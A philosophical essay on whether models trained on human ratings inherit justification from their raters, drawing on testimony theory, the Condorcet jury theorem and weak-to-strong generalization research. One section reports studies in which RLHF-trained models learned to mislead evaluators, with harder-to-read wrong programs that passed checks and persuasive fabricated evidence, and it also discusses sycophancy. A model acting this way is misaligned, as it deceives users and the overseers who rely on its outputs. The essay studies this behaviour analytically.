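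## Whether a model trained on ratings stands to its raters as a hearer to a speaker

The comparison between rating and testimony depends on whether a rating counts as a claim. When a pharmacist answers a customer's question, she makes a claim that the customer can believe, doubt or ask her to defend. The ten people who compared the two answers about drugs said nothing about drugs themselves and only picked one text over the other. If that choice asserts nothing, it is hard to see how a model trained on it could be accepting their testimony.

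### Rating and telling

Like Hinchman, Townsend (2021), in *The Epistemology of Collective Testimony*, treats telling as an invitation to take the speaker's word. Townsend contrasts it with arguing, which offers reasons the audience can assess for itself. A rating is unlike both because it conveys at most that A is better than B, which leaves open whether A is truer, clearer or merely more polite. Coyne points out that a developer can ask raters which output they prefer without asking them for evidence about anything.

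The developer can make rating more like telling by changing the question. One of Coyne's examples is asking raters whether they think an output is true, given what they know. A rater who says yes to answer A makes a claim about drugs, but she makes it to the developer, not to the model, and she may not know which model her answer will train. So the assurance view gives the model no justification, because nobody has assured it of anything. When raters only state preferences, Burge's Acceptance Principle doesn't help either, since it covers claims that somebody presents as true. If anyone is in a hearer's position, it is the developer, who can question the raters and discard answers that look careless.

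Even developers mostly use ratings without believing the raters. Townsend imagines an enemy who always tries to deceive you about some matter but is also always wrong about it, so that what she tells you is true. You can learn from what she says without taking her word for it. Similarly, if tests showed that lay raters nearly always prefer the wrong answer about drug interactions, a developer could swap the labels on those comparisons and get better training data. Miranda Fricker's *Group Testimony?* contrasts a good informant, whom an inquirer trusts to answer a question, with a mere source of information, such as a barometer, or a friend whose sunburnt nose shows that the afternoon was sunny. Developers use raters more as sources of information than as informants.

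Some ratings may not even express a preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on sixty years of research showing that people often answer survey questions about which they have no opinion. In a 1964 study by Converse, people who were asked the same political questions months apart answered almost at random. Others make up a preference on the spot or understand the question differently. "Helpful" might mean informative to one rater and comforting to another. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from existing data, the majority's verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts.

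Those raters were judging harm rather than pharmacology, so the figure doesn't carry over to the drug case. But the mechanism plausibly does, because a lay rater shown two accounts of how the body clears a drug must still pick one. Screening raters for consistency would help only so much, since a rater who always prefers the more confident answer is perfectly consistent.

### Verdicts that no single rater gave

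Even if each rater sincerely told the developer something, the reward model would learn from all of them together, and the result may not match what any of them said. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank them red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Standard RLHF in effect uses the Borda count, a voting method that gives an option one point each time a voter ranks it above a rival. Red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2. Nobody ranked the colours in that order, and red wins even though three of the five people put blue first.

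*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports that RLHF favours an option that beats every other head to head if the developer has a single rater judge each comparison. But there may be no such option. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) discusses the Condorcet paradox, in which majority preferences form a cycle even though each person's ranking is consistent. Suppose three raters rank three answers A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce these majorities, and because the case is symmetrical, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same score, although none of the raters thinks they are equally good.

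This means that there may be no speaker whose knowledge or evidence the pooled verdict passes on, though the verdict need not be less accurate than the individual ones. Philosophers have met the same difficulty with groups. In 2014 the head of the Norwegian police announced that there was a serious, credible threat of a terrorist attack within days. Townsend imagines a background to this real announcement in which one expert decides whether the threat is serious, another whether it is credible and a third whether it is imminent. Each disagrees with the others on some point but accepts their authority, and the head of police has no view. Nobody in the service personally believes the whole announcement, yet it seems the public can learn from it.

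*Group Assertion* (Lackey 2017) argues that a group usually asserts things through a spokesperson with authority to speak for it. In one example, the tobacco company Philip Morris hires a spokesperson to say that smoking is safe. When a journalist asks about disease X, which nobody at the company has heard of, the spokesperson replies that smoking doesn't cause it. Lackey holds that the company has asserted this. A reward model resembles the spokesperson in that it scores answers to questions no rater has seen, but it only assigns a number, whereas a spokesperson intends to convey a claim on the group's behalf.

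Lackey also considers a case much closer to RLHF. Three committee members each upload different information to an automated system, which combines it and publishes a conclusion none of them knew. She denies that the conclusion is, strictly speaking, the committee's assertion, since nobody intended to convey it. Readers learn it from the system rather than from the group, and the members could learn it themselves by reading the report. In *on testimony*, speaking to Marshall, she accepted as group testimony a version in which a spokesperson conveys the combined result. The difference seems to be that a person puts the result forward.

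On Fricker's stricter account, a group testifies only if its members jointly commit themselves to being trustworthy on the subject. Lackey objects that this confuses being a testifier with being a good one, since liars testify without such a commitment. The ten raters wouldn't qualify on either account, because they worked separately, made no joint commitment and appointed nobody to speak for them.

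*Epistemic Structure in Non-Summative Social Knowledge* defends a more generous view of what groups know than Lackey's. A group can know something that no member knows if it has a structure that functions appropriately for its purposes, and the structure may include devices that process information. By this standard, a company might know that answer B is right through its raters and its reward model. But a structure that sends questions about drugs to people with no medical knowledge is badly suited to finding out about drugs, whereas the police service in Townsend's story gave each question to an expert on it.

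### Training as a kind of trust

Hearers have responsibilities too, and Quinn, who believes whatever Kevin says, fails to meet them. Training on ratings looks similar, and a little algebra shows how far the similarity goes. At the optimum of the objective that developers use, the odds that the trained model gives answer A rather than B are

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)} \times e^{(r_A-r_B)/\beta}$$

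This has the same form as Bayes' theorem, which also multiplies prior odds by a factor. For a careful hearer, the factor reflects how much likelier the speaker is to make the claim if it is true than if it is false. In training, it depends on the scores and on the developer's choice of $\beta$. (The odds also concern which answer the model gives, rather than how strongly it believes anything.)

Suppose that medical texts had already made the model four times as likely to give B as A. The eight-to-two vote produces a score gap of ln 4 in favour of A, so with $\beta$ equal to 1 the model ends up giving each answer half the time. If the lay raters would have preferred the confident answer just as often had it been right, their vote carries no information about the drugs. A hearer who knew this would multiply the odds by 1 and continue to favour B by four to one. The training step does not correct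 for this unless the developer builds in a correction, for example by giving some raters less weight.

A reductionist would therefore say that the model has no reasons of its own to trust its raters, and Lackey's hybrid view, which requires much weaker reasons, leads to the same conclusion. A defender might compare the model to a young child, whom Elizabeth Fricker excuses from needing positive reasons. But trusting others works fairly well for children because the people around them usually know what they are talking about and want them to learn it. For a model, the nearest equivalent is a developer who chooses raters carefully and tests them. That can make the process more discriminating, much as Audi thought a school might do for Stella's pupils by allowing only truths into its lessons. So training on ratings does little for the model by itself, and much depends on who the raters are.

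### The case for inheritance

A poor hearer can still end up with reliable answers. Stella passes on what good books say without believing it, and a developer could set up a similar chain. Suppose clerks who know no pharmacology look up each pair of drugs in a current reference work and choose the answer that agrees with it, and that their choices are right 95% of the time. On new questions of the same kind, the trained model gives the answer they would have chosen 90% of the time. If there are only two possible answers, and the model is equally likely to depart from the clerks whether they are right or wrong, its share of right answers is

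$$0.95 \times 0.90 + 0.05 \times 0.10 = 0.86$$

If lay raters who choose correctly 20% of the time had done the rating instead, the same calculation would give 0.26. The training is identical in both cases, and neither the clerks nor the lay raters know any pharmacology. The results differ because the clerks' choices depend on work that competent people did earlier.

This is a good argument that reliability can pass from raters to a model without anybody in between knowing the facts. It also fits Lackey's emphasis on reliable words over belief. But the comparison with Stella is incomplete, because her pupils come to believe the same claim that was in her books, whereas the model answers questions about pairs of drugs that no clerk ever looked up. Burge's comparison with memory fits this poorly. The 90% figure is a claim about how well the model extends the clerks' choices to new cases, and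 a developer would need evidence for it on each kind of question.

Reynolds describes more exactly what must be preserved along such a chain. He calls an output answerable to the facts to the extent that a mismatch between them can affect what a system produces or what people later accept. Answerability is derivative when it comes from corrections that people made before training ended. For example, researchers found that two drugs interacted, editors changed the reference work, and the clerks followed it in their choices. Answerability is live when a new mismatch can still affect the answer, for instance because the model consults a database that pharmacists keep up to date.

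Derivative answerability requires that the effects of corrections made for accuracy survive both the selection of training material and the training itself. It isn't enough that the material influenced the model. Reynolds observes that propaganda can leave traces as persistent as those of a scientific literature, although the people who revised it were responding to their audience or their party. Ratings also fail the condition if, as with answer A, the model ends up tracking only what raters approve of.

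This condition is different from reliability. Suppose 95 of every 100 drug pairs are harmless together. A model that calls every pair safe is right 95% of the time, but no discovery about an interaction has affected its answers, and it is wrong about every harmful pair, where the answer matters most. A developer who looked only at the overall success rate would miss this.

Reynolds also expects training to preserve the general patterns of a field more consistently than its particulars, such as sources, exact quotations and the defeaters that later emerged for a claim. A doubtful hearer would ask about these particulars. When a customer asks a pharmacist how she knows something, she can usually name the reference work, whereas a model may name one that doesn't exist.

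Suppose researchers discover next month that another common pair of drugs is dangerous. A model whose training has finished can't take account of this by itself. Giving it access to the news would help but might not be enough. For what Reynolds calls corrective control, the discovery must reach the system, and the system must register the mismatch and get a signal that doesn't just repeat the original error. The signal must also be specific enough to guide a repair, and the repair must come in time. A user who points out the mistake may get a better answer in the same conversation, while the next user gets the old one. An automatic check can supply this control during training, but it doesn't enable the finished model to correct new errors.

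A belief can be justified without live correction. A printed handbook offers none, yet a reader can be justified in believing its entries on drugs that doctors have prescribed for decades. Live correction matters more for a drug approved last month, because new findings about it are much more likely.

### From the model to the user

A user who reads answer B is at least reading a claim about drugs. The claim is in ordinary language and replies to a question, so it looks more like testimony than a rating does. But it is unclear whether the claim has a speaker.

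*AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (Freiman 2024) identifies three assumptions that lead philosophers to deny that machines testify. They assume that a testifier must have intentions, be open to assessment as rational and responsible, and be something people can trust rather than merely rely on. Freiman agrees that machines lack these features. Freiman and Miller had earlier called what machines offer instead "quasi-testimony", and Freiman now develops the idea under the name "AI-testimony". To count as AI-testimony, an output must state or imply a claim, an AI system must generate it without direct human involvement, and the user must experience it much as they would a person's statement. A recorded announcement at a railway station doesn't count, because a person composed it. Any responsibility for the claim lies with the people and institutions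 behind the system.

Under Freiman's wording of the definition, a user who receives a claim in this way gains knowledge if the claim is true. That is too generous, since a model that hit on answer B by luck would not give the user knowledge. The definition is more useful as a description of a way of receiving claims. Knowledge would also require reliability or some other source of justification.

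Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that models can't transmit knowledge in the way people typically do. Almotahari draws on Paul Grice's account of conversation as a cooperative activity in which speakers try to be informative, truthful, relevant and clear. According to Almotahari, this cooperation requires discursive respect, a disposition to give proper weight to what the other person wants from the conversation and act accordingly. When people depend on one another in a joint project, someone who benefits from this respect without returning it is free riding. So if models had discursive respect, their users would owe them the same. Almotahari argues that users don't owe models this respect, so models must lack it. They therefore can't cooperate in Grice's sense or make assertions of the sort that transmit knowledge between people.

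Much depends on the claim about what users owe. An opponent could say that a model can fit its answers to a user's needs without obligating the user, and that this fit is what helps the user learn. Freiman and Miller make the related point that passengers seem to learn the same thing in the same way whether an employee or a computer makes an announcement over an airport loudspeaker. Almotahari replies that nothing could serve the function of discursive respect without also having its moral standing. Even if this is right, it concerns how models transmit knowledge, and users may still get that knowledge. Almotahari allows that models may be like reliable clocks, which indicate the time without telling anybody anything. A person can be justified in believing a clock, but the justification has to do with the clock's accuracy.

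At UC Irvine's *Epistemology of AI Conference* (2026), John Greco compared four models of how people come to know things from AI: an external instrument, an artificial agent, an extended agent and a group agent. He leans towards using different models for different technologies. On the instrument model, the chatbot in the drug case is like a blood pressure monitor, and the user needs some reason to think it accurate. If it is an artificial agent, its own competence matters, as a pharmacist's does. If it extends the user's thinking, it matters how well the user has learned to work with it, so this model suits a doctor who consults it every day better than someone asking a single question. A group agent might include the developers and perhaps the raters, but then we must ask again whether such a group is organised to find out about drugs. For someone asking a single question, the instrument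 model seems to fit best.

Edward Mark proposed at the same conference that models can produce indirect reports of what some speaker would say. On his account, a user is justified in believing a report if the speaker is an authority on the subject and has asserted the claim, the model reports it reliably, and the user justifiably believes that the model does so. The claim would then come from a real speaker, but it is hard to say who that speaker would be for answer A. The raters are not authorities and asserted nothing, and an answer that draws on thousands of texts may not match any one person's statement.

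Which of these descriptions is correct may matter less than it seems. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), a Virginia Tech thesis, recommends treating AI systems as if they were human testifiers, much as scientists use analogies, without revising the concept of testimony to include them. This is sensible as long as one keeps track of where the analogy stops holding. A user can ask about a model's track record just as they would about a doctor's, but a model's confident tone doesn't show that anyone has staked a reputation on its answer.

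Angjelin Hila's *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* instead separates reliability from understanding. Hila argues that models come close to having justification in the reliabilist's sense but have no reflective justification. They pass on information whose basis people worked out beforehand. This describes the model that learned from the clerks quite well, but not answer A, which had no such basis, and it would not cover a proof that a model found before any person did. People who can't grasp the grounds for a claim can still meet Hila's standard for users by consistently assessing how reliable their sources are, so a user doesn't have to be able to read a clinical trial.

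### What the answer, the developer and the user gain

The model's own answer gains no justification through testimony, because no rater told the model anything and training gave it no way to weigh what they might have meant. A reliabilist can still count the answer as justified if the model has beliefs and the process behind them is reliable enough on questions of that kind. This could reasonably apply to the model that learned from the clerks, at 86%, but not to the one that learned from the lay raters, at 26%. An internalist would also require that the model have access to reasons, which a preference for one answer over another doesn't provide.

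The developer can be a hearer in the ordinary sense if the raters make claims. When pharmacists report that answer B is true, they give the developer testimony about those two drugs. They don't testify that the trained model will be reliable, which they are in no position to know. The developer has to infer the model's reliability from the raters' competence and from how well the model extends their judgments to new questions.

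A user who knows none of this has little more than the answer itself. At the Irvine conference, Nikolaj Pedersen argued that many true beliefs based on AI don't amount to knowledge because they could too easily have been false. He drew on image classifiers, which can be fooled by changes too small for people to see, so it is uncertain how far his point extends to chatbots. Even without knowledge, a user can have a justified belief, most simply by learning how reliable the model is. Suppose the company that built the model announces, through an authorised spokesperson, that the model correctly answered 95% of test questions about long-established drugs. On Lackey's account, the company itself has asserted this. If the user's two drugs are long-established and nothing suggests a mistake, the user may be justified in believing answer B partly on the company's word, and can hold the company responsible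 if the figure is false.

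## When a model is more reliable than its raters, and when less

The model that learned from the clerks was right 86% of the time, compared with 95% for the clerks. But a model can also be right more often than any of its raters, because combining many judgments cancels some of their mistakes and because the model may already have information that the raters lack. It can also do much worse than the raters' past record suggests if it learns to give wrong answers that they approve of.

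### Averaging raters' judgments

Suppose three raters each choose the right answer to a drug question 70% of the time, and one rater's mistakes have no connection with another's. The majority is right if all three raters are right or if exactly two of them are, so its chance of being right is

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784$$

The panel is right 78.4% of the time, although none of its members is right more than 70% of the time. The majority of fifteen such raters would be right about 95% of the time, and the majority of a very large panel would be right nearly 100% of the time.

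This is Condorcet's jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 in a work on voting. It assumes that there are two possible answers, that voters report what they really think, and that each is more likely to be right than wrong. It also assumes that votes are independent given the correct answer, so if you know which answer is correct, learning one person's vote doesn't help you predict another's. If voters are usually wrong, a majority is wrong even more often than a single voter. Lay raters who choose correctly 20% of the time would produce a correct majority only 10.4% of the time in panels of three, and almost never in a very large panel.

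Fitting a reward model to many raters' comparisons is much like taking a vote, so when Condorcet's conditions hold, the trained model may be more reliable than every rater. A reliabilist can accept that its answers are then better justified than any single rater's opinion. This is harder to explain on the transmission view, because no rater had that much justification to pass on. In Jäger and Shackel's small-scale version, the speaker and the hearer needed separate grounds, and Condorcet's theorem similarly requires that voters' mistakes be independent. A developer who relies on averaging therefore needs some reason, beyond the number of raters, to think that their mistakes are independent.

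### Errors that raters share

Raters can also be right 70% of the time and make many of their mistakes together. Suppose a fifth of drug questions are misleading, perhaps because the wrong answer sounds more confident, and raters get only 20% of these right. They get 82.5% of the other questions right. Each rater's overall record is the same as before:

$$0.2 \times 0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.825 = 0.04 + 0.66 = 0.70$$

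A panel of three is now right about 75.6% of the time instead of 78.4%. As the panel grows very large, its accuracy levels off at 80%, because it gets every ordinary question right and every misleading one wrong. A single rater was right about one misleading question in five, so enlarging the panel loses those few correct judgments.

The developer cannot tell from the votes which questions are misleading. About 80 raters in 100 pick the wrong answer on a misleading question, and about 82 or 83 pick the right answer on an ordinary one, so the margin is nearly the same in both cases.

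Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, describe the general problem for numerical judgments. If $f$ is the truth and $e_j$ is the error of supervisor $j$, then that supervisor's judgment is

$$g_j = f + e_j$$

If we add any amount $h$ to the truth and subtract it from every rater's error, every judgment stays the same. For example, three experts might put the highest safe dose of a drug at 48, 50 and 52 milligrams. The true figure could be 50, or it could be 30, with all three experts about 20 milligrams too high. We can learn how their errors differ by comparing their answers, but we can't learn how large an error they share.

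A study of A/B tests suggests that experienced people can be unreliable as a group, even in their own field. In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of a web page to different visitors and records which version leads more of them to buy or sign up. Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, asked 15 practitioners, each with at least two years' experience, to predict the winners of 50 real tests from screenshots. The original page had won half of the tests, so always choosing the changed page would have been right 50% of the time. The practitioners were right 48.5% of the time, and their majority vote was right on 24 of the 50 tests. They did no better on the predictions they felt most confident about.

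The majority's failure doesn't by itself show that the practitioners shared errors. At 48.5% accuracy, even 15 independent voters would gain nothing by voting. The better evidence is that they agreed with one another far more than with the results. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, pairs of practitioners averaged 0.53 with each other, while their agreement with the actual outcomes was about zero. A standard formula converts the correlation between votes, $\rho$, into the number of independent votes that a panel of $n$ people is worth:

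$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With 15 people and a correlation of 0.54, this comes to about 1.8. If the correlation stayed the same, an unlimited number of practitioners would still be worth fewer than two. (A high correlation isn't always a bad sign, because people who all know the answer also vote alike. But these practitioners evidently didn't know it.)

Dooskin labels this result exploratory, and the accuracy estimate is imprecise because there were only 50 tests. Dooskin's company also sells software for predicting A/B tests, so it benefits if human experts do badly. But its own AI judges had much the same weakness. Two different models agreed with each other at 0.74 on the same scale but with the outcomes at only about 0.2, and a panel of 16 AI votes was equivalent to roughly two independent votes. Replacing human raters with AI models may therefore leave the developer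 with just as few independent opinions.

Hearing the same prediction from 15 experienced people seems like an excellent reason to believe it. Learning that they all rely on the same folk wisdom about web pages is a defeater, because it removes most of the support their number appeared to give.

### How a model can outperform the people it imitates

Training can average many people's choices without an explicit vote. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained language models only to predict the next move in records of online chess games. One model was trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and another on games by players rated up to 1300, yet both played at a rating of about 1500.

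This depended on a setting called temperature. At temperature 1, a model that has learned its data perfectly makes each move as often as the players did, so if 70% of them would capture a piece, it captures the piece 70% of the time. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a model can't outperform the best of its experts when all of them face the same positions, since its expected result is the average of theirs. Near temperature 0, the model almost always makes the most popular move, which amounts to taking a majority vote. If weak players blunder in different ways, the vote removes most of those blunders. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them, and Zhang and colleagues connect this with a lack of diversity in its data.

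Lowering the setting $\beta$ in RLHF has a similar effect, which helps only if most raters preferred the right answer.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied the effect with invented facts, so they knew exactly what each source got right. They simulated experts who wrote short texts about fictional people and places, then trained GPT-2, a small older language model, on the texts. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model completed more than 80% of the facts correctly.

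This doesn't contradict Condorcet, even though each expert was usually wrong, because these questions had many possible answers and the experts' mistakes were spread randomly among them. If 20 experts name the right birthplace and the other 80 name dozens of different places, the right one still gets the most votes. In RLHF, raters usually choose between two answers, so those who are wrong about a pair all make the same choice.

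Abreu and colleagues accept that non-experts often share misconceptions, and describe two other ways to surpass one's sources. One is selection, where people write mostly about what they know. A model that learns about drugs mainly from pharmacists and about contracts mainly from lawyers can be better overall than either group, even if each does badly on the other's subject. This may well happen with the text models first learn from. Raters don't choose their topics, so it's less likely with ratings unless the developer sends the drug questions to pharmacists.

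A model can also combine facts from different sources. Suppose one author writes that a drug blocks a certain liver enzyme, and another writes that a second drug leaves the body through the same enzyme. A model trained on both texts might conclude that the drugs interact, although neither author considered this. This is inference rather than testimony, so whether the conclusion is justified depends on the quality of the model's reasoning as well as on its sources.

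### Strong models with weak supervisors

A model can outdo its raters for yet another reason, which is that it learned a great deal before any rater saw it. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI by putting a small model in the place of the human rater. They first trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, making mistakes as it went. They then trained a much larger model on those labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could do. If the small supervisor is right $W$ percent of the time, the student $S$ percent, and the copy that had correct answers $C$ percent, then the share of the performance gap that the student recovers is

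$$\frac{S-W}{C-W}$$

A student that scores 75%, when its supervisor scores 60% and its ceiling is 90%, has recovered half the gap. GPT-4 typically recovered about half on language tasks when its supervisor was a GPT-2-level model. Training that also rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even when the supervisor disagreed, raised the figure to nearly 80%. But when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, the typical figure was only about 10%. This result is the closest to RLHF, because reward models perform the same task.

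Burns and colleagues suggest that the supervisor only has to bring out abilities the student already has. But the students also copied some of their supervisors' errors. When a student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during training. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap on language tasks, but finding that moment required the correct answers. Burns and colleagues also warn that their students had been trained on plenty of human-level text, which may have made the right answers unusually easy to bring out. A future model might also imitate human raters more easily than these students imitated small models.

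Researchers have since tried to work out when the effect occurs. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), earlier accounts assumed that the student had greater capacity, that its training included stronger restraints, or that training stopped before the student had absorbed the supervisor's errors. One line of work relates the gain to the student's disagreement with its supervisor. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) states the relation as

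$$\text{Error}_{\text{student}} \le \text{Error}_{\text{teacher}} - (\text{Misfit} - \epsilon)$$

where the misfit is the discrepancy between the student's predictions and the teacher's labels, and $\epsilon$ is a remainder that has to be small for the result to be useful. A student that copied its teacher exactly would have no misfit and could gain nothing. Of course, disagreeing with a teacher helps only if the student departs from its mistakes, and the conditions that keep $\epsilon$ small are what ensure this.

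Which errors the student copies depends partly on the student. Li and Cai construct two cases in which the supervisors have the same average squared error of 5. In one, the student's error is 3, because it cannot represent the supervisors' largest error and so doesn't learn it. In the other, the student learns that error, and its own error is 6. They also describe two situations that no one could tell apart without verified answers. In one, a student that learns from a given supervisor does better than that supervisor, and in the other it does worse. These proofs cover only linear learners, and training a whole language model is much more complicated, but there is little reason to expect the problem to disappear in more complicated systems.

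More data doesn't necessarily help either. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies misleading patterns, such as a link between confident wording and correct answers that holds only in some of the data. It finds that if the teacher's training data and the examples the teacher later labels differ in this respect, the student can fail to improve even with unlimited examples.

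The best recent results come from methods that use some verified answers. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) used questions with known answers to train a filter that predicts, from a small teacher model's internal activity, whether each of its answers is right. They then applied the filter to other sets of questions. In one test, the teacher answered only 43.1% of multiple-choice questions correctly. The student model scored 73.8% before training. It scored 74.7% after training on a random selection of the teacher's answers, 76.7% on answers where two teachers agreed, 80.9% on answers selected by the filter, and 81.2% on correct answers. The filter was therefore much better than agreement between weak teachers for choosing training answers, although it worked less well when the format of the task changed.

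In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set nine AI agents to look for better methods of weak supervision. On a set of chat preferences, the agents' best method recovered 97% of the gap, compared with 23% for researchers who had spent a week adjusting earlier methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) adds that the agents' method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in programming, but brought no significant improvement on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model. The agents could submit unlimited attempts to a server that scored them against the correct answers, so those answers determined which method the agents kept, even though the student never trained on them.

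In all this work, much of the student's reliability comes from its earlier learning, not from its supervisor. The student is like a well-read pupil whose teacher's muddled hints remind her of something she has read. A reliabilist may well count her answer as justified, but the justification doesn't come from the teacher. So a model can be reliable even if its raters are untrained, and having good raters doesn't guarantee that it will be.

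### When training rewards approval

So far the raters' errors have stayed fixed while the model learned from them. But training also changes which answers the raters see. Suppose half of a model's answers are true before training, and raters approve 90% of the true ones and 30% of the false ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an approved answer is true is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.3} = 0.75$$

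Training makes approved kinds of answer more common. Among the false answers, it discourages those that raters catch and encourages those they miss. If raters come to approve 80% of false answers as a result, and half the answers are still true, the same calculation gives

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.8} \approx 0.53$$

Approval is now barely better evidence than a coin toss. But the overall approval rate has risen from 60% to 85%, so a developer who looked only at that rate would think the model had improved.

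Raters can start to miss more of a model's errors without becoming any worse at judging a given answer, just as customs officers might catch most smugglers only until the smugglers learn where they look. Hiring more raters won't help much if they all miss the same things.

Training for approval can also make more answers true, because a true answer is often the easiest way to win approval, and this could offset the damage. With the new approval rates, an approved answer would again be 75% likely to be true if the share of true answers among all the model's answers rose from half to about 73%. The outcome therefore depends on whether training more easily makes answers true or only makes them look true, which will vary with the subject and the raters.

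Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the effects of ordinary training methods. One of their models read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. They trained it with reward models that had learned either from people's judgments of similar arguments or from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. Another model wrote computer programs, for which there were too few human ratings to learn from. The researchers had noticed that people who checked programs mostly tried a few simple tests, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest available tests.

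Evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. For the reading questions, 35 people had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For the programs, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes each and could run the code. All the evaluators earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
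|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' accuracy hardly improved. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports a 1.8-point fall in correctness alongside the 9.4-point rise in approval. With the reward model that had learned from similar arguments, evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time on a question with two possible answers, which is worse than guessing. If their errors were independent, Condorcet's theorem would predict that a larger panel would usually do even worse.

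The evaluators were making an effort, and those who checked programs spent slightly longer on the ones written after training. But wrong programs had become harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator thought of. Arguments for wrong answers had become more consistent, and their made-up evidence was more convincing.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being correct in the same study, accuracy rose and wrong outputs misled evaluators much less. This suggests that the problem came from rewarding a flawed stand-in for correctness, not from reinforcement learning itself. The models were small by today's standards, the evaluators had little time, and the programming reward only imitated human ratings. The percentages may therefore not apply to current systems, where developers can also check programs automatically. But the same incentive remains on questions that can't be checked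 automatically.

Later events and research fit this picture, though they concern somewhat different failures. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts Sharma and colleagues' finding that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched a user's existing beliefs, and that training for such preferences sometimes sacrificed truth for agreement. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its chatbot model GPT-4o because it was excessively flattering. People could see the flattery, whereas Wen's evaluators mostly missed the errors. *The Policy Cliff* argues that the models in Wen's experiment shifted abruptly from the ideal to a persuasive style that suited the flawed reward. If so, a developer can't assume that small flaws in the ratings will have only a small effect on the model.

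Lang and Forré propose to correct for raters' mistakes by modelling what the raters believed. If a developer knew that the eight lay raters had preferred answer A because they thought it was true, it could treat their votes as support for truth rather than for A. In principle, such feedback can reveal exactly what the raters value if their beliefs cover enough of the possible combinations of features. But to reward true answers, the developer still needs a way to recognise them, which the raters can't provide on the drug question. Lang and Forré suggest that the internal representations of large AI models might supply the missing information, but leave this for others to test.

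### Whether a past record still supports trust

Suppose that before training, pharmacists checked a sample of the answers that raters had approved and found that 75% were true. That figure may not hold after training, even though the raters, their instructions and the subject are the same, because the model has since learned what these raters approve. Here the generality problem has a practical answer. The useful description of the process is "raters judging answers from a model trained to please them", and the old sample doesn't show how well that process works.

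A local reductionist would say that the developer has lost its reasons for trusting the raters and needs new ones. A non-reductionist would say that the developer has learned of a defeater, namely that training has targeted the raters' approval, and that a new check could cancel it. The pharmacists would have to review answers from the trained model, including some that the raters rejected, and the developer would have to repeat the check after further training.

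Averaging and weak supervision create a milder version of the same problem. The large panel was right 80% of the time because a fifth of the questions were misleading. If half of users' questions are misleading, a model that matches the panel's verdicts will be right only 50% of the time, even though neither the panel nor the model has changed. Similarly, if a student model outdoes its supervisor on familiar drugs because it has read about them, its success is no reason to expect the same for a drug approved last month.

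Users have another problem, because they tend to be impressed by the same things as raters. If training selected answer A because people like them found such answers convincing, then finding it convincing themselves is even slighter evidence in its favour than it would be for a text that nobody had optimised. The evaluators in the reading experiment approved about two-thirds of the wrong answers the model gave after training, even though they had the passage in front of them.

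## Whether checking a model against its own raters can support trust in them

Having pharmacists review a trained model's answers takes time and money. A cheaper test is to set aside some of the raters' comparisons before training, then count how often the trained model picks the answer the raters preferred. If it does so on 95% of these held-out comparisons, a developer might take this as a sign that the model has learned to recognise right answers, and perhaps also that the raters knew their subject. Whether either conclusion follows depends on when support for one claim carries over to another, which philosophers have studied with simpler examples.

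### When support carries over

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transmission of Justification and Warrant* (2013) gives an example from the philosopher Crispin Wright. Three hours ago, Jones ate a large risotto made with a poisonous toadstool. This is evidence that Jones has absorbed a lethal dose of its toxins, from which it follows that Jones will soon die. For someone who hears about the risotto and draws this inference, the reason to think the dose lethal provides a reason to expect Jones's death, so the justification for the premise transmits to the conclusion.

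More exactly, a person's justification for a claim $p$, based on evidence $e$, transmits to a consequence $q$ under three conditions. The evidence must justify the person in believing $p$, the person must know that $q$ follows from $p$, and at least part of their justification for $q$ must come from these two facts. Under the weaker principle of closure, anyone who has justification for $p$ and knows that $q$ follows from it also has justification for $q$, but that justification may come from somewhere else.

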